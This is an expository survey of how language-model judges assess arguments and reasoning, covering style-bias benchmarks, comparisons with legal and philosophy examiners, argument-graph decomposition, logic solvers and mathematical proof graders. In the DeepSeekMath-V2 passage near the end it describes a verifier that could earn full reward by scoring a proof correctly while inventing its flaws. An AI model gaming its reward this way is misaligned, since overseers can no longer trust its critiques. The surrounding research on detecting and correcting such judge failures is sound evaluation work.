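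Researchers still used RM-Bench in November 2026, for example in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), but newer benchmarks cover more kinds of bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) also uses JudgeBiasBench, which has separate tests for length, appeals to authority, assertiveness, flattery and three other features. General benchmarks have become harder too. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation, but reports that GPT-4o and leading reward models score only about 64% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to difficult questions. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), small judge models scored 72% to 79% on RewardBench and 48% to 56% on its successor, RewardBench 2, which usually requires picking the best of four responses. A low score on these general benchmarks may result from a lack of knowledge as easily as from a bias towards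 style.

The most detailed recent test, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), varied form and substance separately. A language model wrote 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the presentation, for instance by sounding more confident or making the idea seem grander. Others removed the supporting substance, added logical flaws or added useful content. Judge models scored the more substantial version higher in only 50.4% of pairs. When a plain but substantial version was paired with a weak but persuasively presented one, they scored the substantial one higher 55.4% of the time.

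These figures, both near 50%, could come from guessing or from frequent ties between the two versions, because the scoring counts a tie as a failure. Ji and colleagues then added a program that gives the judge a description of the text's style and a warning not to reward it. The two figures rose to 75.9% and 89.9%, while their index of sensitivity to style fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the judges responding more to substance.

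### Judges and professional examiners

Professional exams offer a harder comparison, because the examiners know what a good answer needs. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three language models in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a legal judgment. The official committee marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The table lists the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

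| Model that wrote the judgment | Use of legal provisions (of 30) | Language (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overvalued style and wordiness. This fits two of the judgments, where the marks are close on language and far apart on law. It doesn't fit Bielik's judgment, which the committee found too terse to understand. GPT-4o still gave it 85, so style and wordiness can't fully explain its marks. GPT-4o may have been lenient, or unable to tell whether a legal provision applied to the case. The comparison covers only three texts and one judge model, which is now old, and the committee knew that language models had written the texts.

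The Thai bar exam's official rubric, by contrast, gives a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning at most 1 point out of 10, less than a wrong conclusion with good reasoning. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 judge models grade the same 15 answers using this rubric.

One candidate reached the correct conclusions but didn't cite the decisive provision, an exception for people who act in good faith. The three examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8. Three leading judge models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three models mentioned the missing provision in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it because of how the answer was written. The rubric doesn't cover this kind of omission. One examiner considered the reasoning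 unusable and two considered it good, while the judge models all rated it "acceptable", a category that no examiner chose. The examiners' average is 5.3, so comparing the judge models only with that average would show excellent agreement.

Across the 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among these three judge models and only 0.36 among the examiners. Nearly all of the difference comes from three answers with the same omission. Without them, alpha is 0.79 among the models and 0.73 among the examiners. None of the 26 judge models consistently took the strict examiner's view of those three answers, so the models' high agreement hid a real dispute about the law. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, gave the three answers 7.5 or 8 because their conclusions were correct, even though its explanations described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete.

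Philosophers test a definition by looking for cases it gets wrong. If a game is defined as "an activity done for fun", poker played by a stressed professional is a counterexample. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write such counterexamples and then judge whether they worked. Opus accepted 60% of a sample of 60, while five human raters, three of them graduate students in philosophy, accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 cases where Opus and a rater disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it. One such counterexample involved children's make-believe without rules, which Opus counted as a game and four of the five raters did not.

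Opus therefore accepted about twice as many counterexamples as people did. We can't tell how many of those it accepted were invalid, because there is no answer key and the human raters often disagreed with each other. Their kappas with one another ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, while Opus had a kappa of 0.42 with their majority verdict. A judge can therefore agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be far more lenient. Opus may also have been more lenient because it was judging its own work.

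None of these three studies changed the style of an answer while keeping its content, so they can't show how much of the leniency was due to style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) did. It took 72 student answers to mathematics problems that a judge model had misgraded by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format with the same logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points. Some of the errors should have shrunk by chance alone, because the study had selected only large ones, so untidy presentation was probably not the main cause of the misgrading.

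### Separating style from content

The simplest test is to rewrite an argument in another style without changing its content and see whether its cogency score stays the same. Any rewording may move a score a little, so the tester also needs a neutral paraphrase for comparison. Ji and colleagues include one, and their index of style bias amounts to the average absolute difference between the scores of the restyled version and the paraphrase. Random variation also increases this difference, so a noisy judge with no style bias would still appear biased. The tester can estimate the noise by having the judge score the same paraphrase twice.

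It is especially hard to change how confident a text sounds without changing what it claims. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which examines peer review by language models, gives instructions for making a paper sound less certain without changing the strength or scope of its claims. But "a lower limit may reduce injuries" is a weaker claim than "a lower limit would reduce injuries", and it needs less evidence. A judge might be right to score the two differently, so people have to check whether each pair of texts makes the same claims.

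As Ji and colleagues point out, an assessor that gives every text a 5 passes the rewriting test perfectly, so the tester must also break a premise while keeping the style. In the councillor's passage, "Our streets are much like theirs" could become "Our streets are nothing like theirs". The length and tone hardly change, but the comparison no longer supports the conclusion, so the score should fall. If it does, the judge may have followed the argument, or it may only have reacted to a sentence that sounds out of place. A false injury figure would read more naturally, but the judge can only detect that error if it knows the correct figure, which the tester can supply separately.

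A tester can also improve an argument's content instead of damaging it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* had the same model argue both sides of a court case but gave only one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. In each of the eight combinations of advocate and judge, that side won between 51% and 68% of the verdicts. Better material evidently helped, though sometimes only slightly.

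Crossing the two edits shows how style and content compare. Suppose a tester writes 100 arguments in four versions each, and a judge scores them all from 1 to 10. The average scores in this table are invented:

| | Premises intact | One premise broken | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Polished style | 7.6 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| **Effect of style** | 1.6 | 2.0 | |

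The average effect of content is (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 points, and the average effect of style is (1.6 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.8 points. Polish therefore raises the score more than twice as much as a broken premise lowers it. The broken premise also lowers the score less in polished text, perhaps because it is harder to notice there or because scores bunch together near the top of the scale.

If the tester had compared only polished, intact arguments with plain, broken ones, the judge would have looked excellent. The gap would have been 7.6 − 5.0 = 2.6 points, the sum of the average effects of content and style. Ordinary collections of arguments often resemble this comparison, because people who argue well tend to write well. Comparing plain, intact arguments with polished, broken ones gives 6.0 − 7.0 = −1.0, the effect of content minus the effect of style, so on average this judge scores the broken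 arguments higher. RM-Bench's Easy and Hard comparisons follow the same pattern.

With lighter polish or a worse error, content might have affected the scores more than style did, so the table doesn't establish that style generally has the larger effect on this judge. Averages can also hide opposite effects in different arguments, so the tester should count how often the judge scores the broken version higher. Having people score the same four versions would show whether the judge does any worse than they do.

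A further complication is that a judge can become more lenient without becoming worse at telling good answers from bad. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. Adding an ordinary, plausible explanation reduced the share of wrong answers that they rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%. It also reduced the share of correct answers that they rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures how well a judge separates the two groups:

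d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With the averages above, d′ is about 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, a difference too small to be a clear change. The explanations mainly made the judges more lenient. Explanations written to persuade had about the same effect on average as ordinary ones. Generic text with no information about the question made the judges slightly stricter, so the presence of an explanation was not enough by itself to make them more lenient.

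### Reversing the order and controlling for length

When a judge compares two arguments, the tester should also swap them and ask again. In the study of legal arguments, reversing the order changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model and its settings. Eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured either the side they read first or the side they read second. The least stable set-up, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, had no consistent preference, and the side it read first won 51% of the time. Repeating the test in the original order would show how many verdicts change even when the order stays the same. Swapping the arguments does not detect a preference for length, because a judge that always chooses the longer argument gives the same verdict in both orders.

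Length needs its own control. One option is to compare only arguments of similar length. Another is to calculate how closely the judge's scores match human ratings once the part that length can predict is gone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with human ratings and 0.70 with length, and that the human ratings correlate at 0.40 with length. The partial correlation between the judge and people is:

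(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.40²)) ≈ 0.34

About a third of the original correlation has disappeared. That third was not necessarily all bias, because some arguments are longer for good reasons. If the councillor's chatbot had discussed the rebuilt junctions, its passage would have been both longer and better, and the calculation would have removed part of that improvement along with any padding. The calculation also removes only the straight-line effect of length and doesn't correct for formatting or tone. Rewriting the same argument at several lengths, without adding content, is a better test.

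A tester needs to allow for judges that favour less material as well as those that favour more. Among the legal judges, five set-ups significantly favoured the side that made more arguments, and three favoured the side that made fewer.

### When good writing is evidence

Critics of these tests can reply that surface features are often legitimate evidence. Clear writing often accompanies clear thinking, so an assessor that can't check every premise should take it into account. Some qualities of an argument, such as clarity and arrangement, also depend largely on how it is written, and an assessor of effectiveness should respond to style if the audience does. The tests above reveal a fault only when the score is supposed to measure something other than style or its effect on the audience, such as whether the premises support the conclusion.

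Style can be informative even for that purpose. Suppose half of all arguments are good, and 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones are clearly written. Then 80 / (80 + 40), or about 67%, of the clearly written arguments are good, so clarity is useful evidence. Now suppose a language model writes all the arguments, and 98% of both the good and the bad ones are clear. Then 50% of the clear arguments are good, the same as among all arguments, so clarity no longer helps. Clarity is also redundant for an assessor that has already checked the premises and how well they support the conclusion.

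The correlation also breaks down when writers learn what earns marks. Perelman compares a proxy to a large home library, which suggests its owner is well read until people start buying books by the metre. In one batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College, students tried to create coherence by repeating "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. Human readers noticed the pattern immediately. Training a language model on an assessor's scores likewise pushes the model towards whatever style scores well.

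A proxy can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, possibly because coaching schools had students memorise long, well-written passages. It scored essays by African Americans lower than human raters did. Perelman suggests that this is because e-rater is good at detecting non-standard verb forms, which have little to do with the quality of an argument.

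Fluent writing can mislead experienced readers too when it becomes easy to produce. The models' judgments at first seemed legally valid to the Polish examiners, who found the faulty reasoning only when they read more closely.

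## Scoring an argument by taking it apart

Developers can also build assessors that evaluate an argument piece by piece rather than giving the whole text one score. Such an assessor lists the premises and the conclusion, adds premises the writer left unstated, works out which statements support or attack which others, and then evaluates the pieces. It can then link a low score to a specific flaw, such as a doubtful premise or an unanswered objection. Headings and a confident tone should also affect the score less, because this process removes most of them before scoring.

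### From a paragraph to a diagram

Suppose the councillor asks again, and this time the chatbot mentions the junctions:

> Clearly, a lower speed limit would reduce injuries here. The next town cut its limit from 50 to 30 km/h, and road injuries there fell by a fifth within a year. Our streets are much like theirs. Admittedly, that town also rebuilt its three worst junctions that year.

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, describe a system that takes arguments apart through a series of prompts to a language model. On the chatbot's paragraph, its main stages should give something like this:

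| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract the statements that belong to the argument | The predicted fall in injuries, the next town's new limit, its fall in injuries, the similar streets and the rebuilt junctions |
| Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone | "Here" becomes "in the councillor's town"; "clearly" and "admittedly" go |
| Find the conclusion | A lower limit would reduce injuries in the councillor's town |
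| Find what supports or attacks it, then what supports or attacks those statements | The new limit, the fall in injuries and the similar streets support it; the junctions count against it |
| Decide which premises work together | All three supporting statements do, because none gives much support alone |
| Supply unstated premises | The new limit caused the fall; what works in one town will generally work in a similar one |
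| Classify the attacks | The junctions undercut the argument: they leave the fall in injuries standing but offer another explanation for it |
| Draw the graph | Statements are points, and arrows show support and attack, with no loops |

Argumentation theorists call premises that work together *linked* and premises that support a conclusion independently *convergent*. The difference affects the score. If the streets differ, the argument based on the next town fails, but a separate argument based on the physics of braking survives.

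Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook whose author had already diagrammed them. It found the right conclusion in 92.5% of cases and got 80.6% of the links right, though the second figure excludes arguments where the system and the textbook had fewer than two statements in common. Two raters gave its handling of undercutting attacks 2.90 out of 3, but only eight of the arguments contained any.

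On student essays it did far worse. The usual measure there is F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the listed items that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the correct items that the system lists:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The system's F1 for finding the statements was 0.33, compared with 0.85 for a system from 2022, and its F1 for the links between them was close to zero. The benchmark is strict, because a statement counts only if the system marks exactly the same words as the human annotators, and a wrong boundary makes every link to that statement count as wrong. But when the researchers supplied the annotators' own statements, F1 for links on the essays rose only to 0.23, well short of the older system's 0.56. Long texts seem to be difficult for the system. Results also varied considerably between runs, so an assessor built this way could give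 the same paragraph different scores because it had drawn different graphs.

### Reasoning or output format?

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had a similar measurement problem in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories, then gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, which seem low. After reading one model's reasoning traces, however, the researchers questioned whether they were measuring reasoning or format.

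The models often listed several possible conclusions when the answer key had one. A model that lists four, including the right one, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. Models also split conclusions containing "and" into two correct halves, and the judge model gave both halves zero because neither matched the key.

In follow-up tests with five models, telling them how many premises to list raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. The number of premises hints at the answer as well as its format, so not all of the gain shows that the original scores were too low. When Kierans and colleagues gave every model the same improved instructions, the average over all questions rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, so format doesn't explain every difference between models.

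Removing the source text barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, probably because the models had already learned these famous arguments in training. A good score may therefore partly reflect memorization, which would not help with the councillor's paragraph. The scores are also rough. The judge model's agreement with a human rater had a kappa of about 0.52, a language model wrote the reference arguments, and no people took the test for comparison.

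### Asking the critical questions

Once an assessor has identified the kind of argument, it can apply the critical questions that Walton attached to that scheme. The chatbot's paragraph is an argument from analogy, so one question is whether the two towns differ in a relevant way.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, turned this into a test of moral reasoning. Nine models each gave a verdict on 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then matched each argument to a scheme, usually from a list of 13, and reworded the scheme's questions to fit the dilemma. The model that gave the verdict answered them. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored each answer for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, and then scored the defence as a whole. The researchers did this twice, once for the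 reasoning trace and once for the justification the model gave with its verdict.

Most defences scored well. The models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 18.2% of the scorings recorded a failure on any criterion. Nearly all of these failures were for insufficient support, and hardly any were for relevance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its scorings and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while no other model exceeded 13%. Llama's figure is partly an extraction error, because it often did not mark off its answer as instructed and the program then sent the judges the wrong part of the text.

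Henselmans and colleagues support the scores by noting that the two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. Both judges are language models, and people reviewed only the cases where the judges differed. If each judge failed about 18% of the defences, they would agree on about 70% by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.65. On Claude's defences, the judges agreed only 71% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.41 with a failure rate near 55%. GPT-5.4 was about as strict with Claude as Claude was with itself, so self-preference is not an obvious problem, but the two often failed different defences.

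Words such as "might" and "perhaps" made up 1.34% of the text in defences with low scores for local support and 0.88% in the others, while defences with the lowest and highest scores were about equally long. The judges may have penalised the hedged tone itself, or the model's retreat to a weaker claim. Nobody tested which by editing the hedges. Retreating to a weaker claim can also be good reasoning. If the chatbot is asked about the junctions and replies that a lower limit would *probably* reduce injuries *somewhat*, it has improved its argument, yet it could score lower on this rubric. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

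The models defended their reasoning traces slightly better than their justifications, by up to 0.04 points on most criteria. A model defending a trace could see both texts, which may explain some of the advantage. For every model with a readable trace, the trace and the justification fell under different schemes in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Some of these mismatches may be noise, since a single model assigned all the schemes.

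The protocol's main weakness is that it scores the defence as well as the original argument. A model that wrote a paragraph with too little evidence can supply the rest when questioned, and a model that is good at deflecting objections may score well with a bad argument. The judges have no independent source for the facts in a model's answers.

### What a logic solver can certify

For the step from premises to conclusion, an assessor can use a program that checks logic mechanically. Let W(x) mean that a lower limit reduces injuries in town x, and S(x, y) that towns x and y are alike. With n for the next town and c for the councillor's, the argument becomes:

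1. W(n)
2. S(n, c)
3. For all x and y, if W(x) and S(x, y), then W(y)
4. Therefore, W(c)

A solver would certify this argument as valid even if the streets were nothing alike or the junctions explained the entire fall in injuries, because it doesn't check whether the premises are true. It also doesn't check the translation, which distorted a premise here. The unstated premise was that a measure will *generally* work in a similar town, but in line 3 this became a claim that it always will, which is much less believable. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) describes a checker that lets the developer choose other logics, such as conditional logic. Some of these may handle "generally" better, but someone still has to choose the right one.

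In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built an engine that automates the whole sequence. A language model looks for fallacies, reconstructs the argument and translates it into logic. A solver checks validity and removes unused premises. The language model then translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result accurately represents the original text. If either check fails, the engine tries again.

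One example, from a debating handbook, argues that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The engine's first version included a premise covering any two practices that do this. The solver accepted that version, but the judge model flagged the premise because it would also apply to abstinence, which the writer clearly didn't intend. The engine then narrowed the premise to contraception and abortion, and the solver accepted the new version too.

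Any argument can pass the solver if a connecting premise is added. Ryu and colleagues handle arguments that aren't deductive by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." The same addition would make "The moon is full, so a lower limit would reduce injuries" valid. Everything wrong with that argument would then be in the added premise, where the solver can't detect it. Validity after reconstruction therefore means that the list of premises is complete, and is almost no indication of how good the argument is.

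Their results show how far validity and faithfulness can diverge. All of an earlier engine's reconstructions were valid, but a judge model preferred them to the new engine's in only 21.4% of comparisons, leaving out ties. GPT-5.2, simply prompted to reconstruct the arguments, produced valid versions 80.8% of the time, and the judge preferred them to the new engine's in 48.8% of comparisons. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written and approved the new engine's reconstructions, so the 48.8% may understate how well GPT-5.2 did.

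A human expert found 207 of 209 translations into logic correct and agreed with 89.5% of the judge's preferences. The translation figure covers only the step from the reconstructed sentences to the formulas. The overly broad premise in the abortion example arose in the earlier step, from the original text to the sentences.

Reconstructing an argument can also improve it. When a proof fails, the system in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) asks a language model to repair the explanation, for example by adding a missing premise. *ReviewScore* (2025), which introduced the earlier engine, tells its judge to "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages". Such charity is good practice for a reader who wants to learn from an argument, but an assessor that scores the repaired version gives the writer credit for improvements the assessor made.

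### Weighing support against attack

Solvers give a yes or no, but the rebuilt junctions weaken the chatbot's argument without necessarily refuting it. A weighted argument graph can represent this partial weakening. Each statement gets a *base score* between 0 and 1 for its strength on its own, and a formula then adjusts that score to account for the statements that support or attack it.

One such formula is the DF-QuAD rule, which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*. It first combines the strengths of all the supporters, and separately of all the attackers:

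combined strength = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ)

With one supporter, this is just that supporter's strength. If b is the claim's base score, s the combined support and a the combined attack, the claim's final strength is:

- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if support is stronger
- b × (1 − (a − s)) if attack is stronger
- b if they are equal

If the councillor's claim has a neutral base score of 0.5, the evidence from the next town 0.8 and the point about the junctions 0.6, the support is stronger than the attack by 0.2, so the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the point about the junctions gets 0.9 instead, the attack is stronger by 0.1 and the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Changing that one base score moves the claim from more likely than not to less likely than not. The formula can't supply the base score, so an assessor has to, with all the usual difficulties of scoring an argument.

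The claim's score also depends on where the graph attaches an objection. The junctions are an undercutting defeater, so they should attack the supporting evidence instead of the claim. The evidence's score then falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08, and the claim ends at 0.54. This is more sensible than 0.45, because discrediting one argument for a claim shouldn't leave the claim weaker than it was with no argument. Freedman and colleagues' graphs have only one layer, so every objection has to attack the claim directly.

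Their system trains the base scores. One language model writes arguments for and against a factual claim, another gives them base scores, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. A strength of at least 2/3 counts as "true", at most 1/3 as "false" and anything between as "uncertain". Training uses only the correct verdict on each claim, not labels for individual arguments, and adjusts the base scores to move the computed strength towards that verdict.

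On 750 test claims, giving every argument a base score of 0.5 produced 55.5% correct verdicts, and asking an untrained model for the scores produced 58.5%. The best trained scorer reached 67.7%. The same language model got 63.5% when it answered "true", "false" or "uncertain" directly, and 65.9% after training on the labels. Using the graph therefore did not reduce accuracy, but its lead over direct answers is within the margin of error. On a set of real-world claims, the best trained scorer was slightly less accurate than the best direct method (47.1% against 48.5%).

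The scorer with the best verdicts was worse than the untrained model at judging the quality of arguments. Freedman and colleagues had the scorers rank arguments that GPT-5 had written at four levels of quality. The untrained model's rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with the intended order, compared with 0.71 for the scorer with the best verdicts. Extra training on rankings and paraphrases raised this scorer's correlation to 0.92 but cut its accuracy to 58.4%. One possible explanation is that the scorer sees the claim as well as the argument, so it can learn to give high scores to any argument for a claim it recognises as true. That would improve its verdicts without measuring whether the argument supports the claim.

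The system's verdict follows exactly from the graph and the scores, which an ordinary reasoning trace can't guarantee. But the reason an argument scored 0.8 is still hidden inside a language model. The system also doesn't retrieve evidence, and its training depends on claims with known answers, while the councillor's question has no known answer.

### Surface features at the extraction stage

Taking an argument apart removes some surface features. In the chatbot's paragraph, "clearly" is gone by the second stage, and the order of the sentences no longer matters. But the extraction can let other features, such as padding, affect the score again. Suppose the chatbot makes its point about the next town twice in different words, and the extractor counts two supporters at 0.8. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Against an attacker at 0.6, the claim ends at 0.68 instead of 0.6, which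 changes the verdict from "uncertain" to "true" under Freedman and colleagues' thresholds. Pirozelli and colleagues include an optional step that merges repeated statements, and the score depends on how well that step works.

Extractors can also take shortcuts. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained BERT and three similar models to pick out sentences that contain arguments, using 17 datasets. When training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the average of the best F1 scores was 0.79. Nearly all the results on other datasets were lower, and 62% were below 0.65. The researchers then deleted connectives, other function words and punctuation, which left fragments such as "increase routes people transport easily". On average across the datasets, BERT's F1 fell by no more than 0.02 and RoBERTa's didn't fall at all. These models had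 evidently learned more about which topics come up in arguments than about how arguments work. In one dataset, whose labels depended on five markers such as "so" and "but", the shortcut was wording alone. F1 reached 0.96 with the markers and at most 0.59 without them.

Larger models may rely on such shortcuts less, but they can still use them. In *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to choose the missing statement in a chain of reasoning. Its F1 was 0.90 on computer graphics papers and between 0.49 and 0.65 on six other sources. The graphics papers were long, so the wrong options often concerned a different subject, and the model could reject them without following the argument.

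Base scores also depend on wording. When Freedman and colleagues paraphrased arguments, the untrained model's scores for the same argument typically varied by about 0.11, and the most consistent trained scorer's by about 0.07. In the councillor's graph, changing the base score of one supporting argument by 0.11 moves the claim's score by about 0.055, which is small but enough to change a verdict near a threshold.

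Decomposition therefore reduces the effect of surface features on the score, but they can still influence the extraction and the base scores. People can inspect both. A councillor who sees the same evidence counted twice, or thinks 0.6 is too low for the junctions, can correct the graph and recalculate, which nobody can do with a single score of 7 out of 10. To measure how much surface features still matter, a tester could restyle whole arguments, run the original and restyled versions through the pipeline, and compare the graphs as well as the scores.

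Scores from a graph may still agree less with human ratings if people were partly rating features lost in extraction. Ryu and colleagues' training experiments hint at this. They trained a small model on reconstructed arguments before training it on other tasks. It scored 58.5 on a legal reasoning task, compared with 48.6 for a model that had seen only the original arguments, but both scored 41 at predicting the crowd's choices in the Webis dataset. A larger model did gain 2.5 points on the Webis task, so the pattern is far from certain.

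## Scoring reasoning step by step

Language models usually write their reasoning as a series of steps, so an assessor can score a trace one step at a time without first drawing a graph of the argument. Researchers have developed this approach most in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof works and a program can sometimes determine this.

### Early metrics and step labels

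The first automatic metrics for reasoning traces date from about 2023 and were *reference-free*, meaning they needed no worked solution for comparison. ROSCOE is a set of such metrics. Some turn sentences into lists of numbers and measure how closely the steps resemble the question and each other, while others use a small language model to look for contradictions. ReCEval scores each step for correctness (whether it follows from what came before) and informativeness (whether it helps to reach the answer).

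Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, tested ROSCOE and ReCEval on traces about political claims. They damaged the traces to different degrees and checked whether the scores fell as the damage increased, using Somers' D, a rank correlation similar to Kendall's. The correlation was only 0.06 to 0.10 for the average ROSCOE score and below 0.05 for ReCEval. Against human ratings on four other datasets, each method did moderately well on one (0.21 for ROSCOE and 0.26 for ReCEval) and stayed below 0.1 on the other three.

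Their own metric's correlation with human ratings was 0.17 to 0.34, which is better but still low. Much of its sensitivity to damage comes from a component that rewards traces whose neighbouring steps resemble each other more than distant ones do. This component should detect steps that are out of order or off topic, but it could easily miss a false step on the right topic.

A *process reward model* learns from labelled steps instead. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on such labels improved results on the MATH dataset. Human labels are expensive, so some later developers had a model finish the solution several times from each step and counted how often it reached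 the right answer. This method gives a false step a good label if the model usually still reaches the right answer.

### From step scores to a trace score

A developer who has a score for every step still has to combine them. Suppose the chatbot works out how many injuries a lower limit would prevent, and a verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct if the steps before it are. The probabilities here are invented:

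| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. The next town had 50 road injuries in the year before the change and 40 in the year after. | 0.98 |
| 2. That is a fall of a fifth. | 0.99 |
| 3. The lower limit caused the whole fall. | 0.10 |
| 4. Our town has 30 injuries a year, and a fifth of 30 is 6. | 0.98 |
| 5. So a lower limit here would prevent about 6 injuries a year. | 0.95 |

The five step scores average 0.80, which suggests a good trace, but the minimum is 0.10. Their product, 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.95, is about 0.09, which is the probability that the whole chain is correct. A trace with five steps at 0.80 would have the same average, but a minimum of 0.80 and a product of 0.33.

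Averaging also gives padded reasoning a higher score. If the chatbot adds five true but useless steps, each with a probability of 1, the average rises to 0.90 while the minimum and the product stay the same.

The product has a different problem with length, because it shrinks with each step scored below 1. Fifty steps at 0.98 give a product of 0.36, while fifty at 0.999 give 0.95, so a verifier that scores every step slightly too low will fail most long traces. Lightman's team still used the product. Both the product and the minimum also penalise a trace for a mistake corrected later. If the chatbot wrote step 3 and then started again, this time accounting for the junctions, step 3 would still lower the score.

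Mathematicians accept a proof only if all of it is correct, and *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level mathematics, includes a trial in which a proof passes only if a judge model marks every step true. But in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues compared three prompts for judging proofs and found that the one demanding strict step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs. The models may have missed how a later part of a proof resolved an apparent problem in an earlier one.

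### Proof graders and experts

Luong and colleagues built a grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Its average grades for each of 14 models had a correlation with experts' averages of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. They also published IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad that experts graded from 0 to 7. In tests on this set, models sorted individual proofs into four classes (correct, almost, partial and incorrect) without a reference solution. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

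The two results are compatible because the grader can misgrade many proofs and still rank models well. If its errors are independent and typically 2 points per proof, its average over 30 proofs is off by only about 2 / √30 ≈ 0.37 points. Luong and colleagues found that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional solutions, so they recommend using it alongside human graders when individual grades matter. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the same grader also pushed middling proofs to the extremes, for example by calling 98 "almost" proofs correct. An automatically improved version did this for 70.

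A verifier can also give a proof the correct score for the wrong reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to critique a proof and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is an expert's score and s′ the verifier's, so it could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the correct low score and inventing the flaws. The researchers then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average quality of critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the gain may reflect critiques that suit the meta-verifier, since it was used both to train the verifier and to measure the improvement.

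Mathematicians graded the final system's proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. For problems it hadn't fully solved, the system typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

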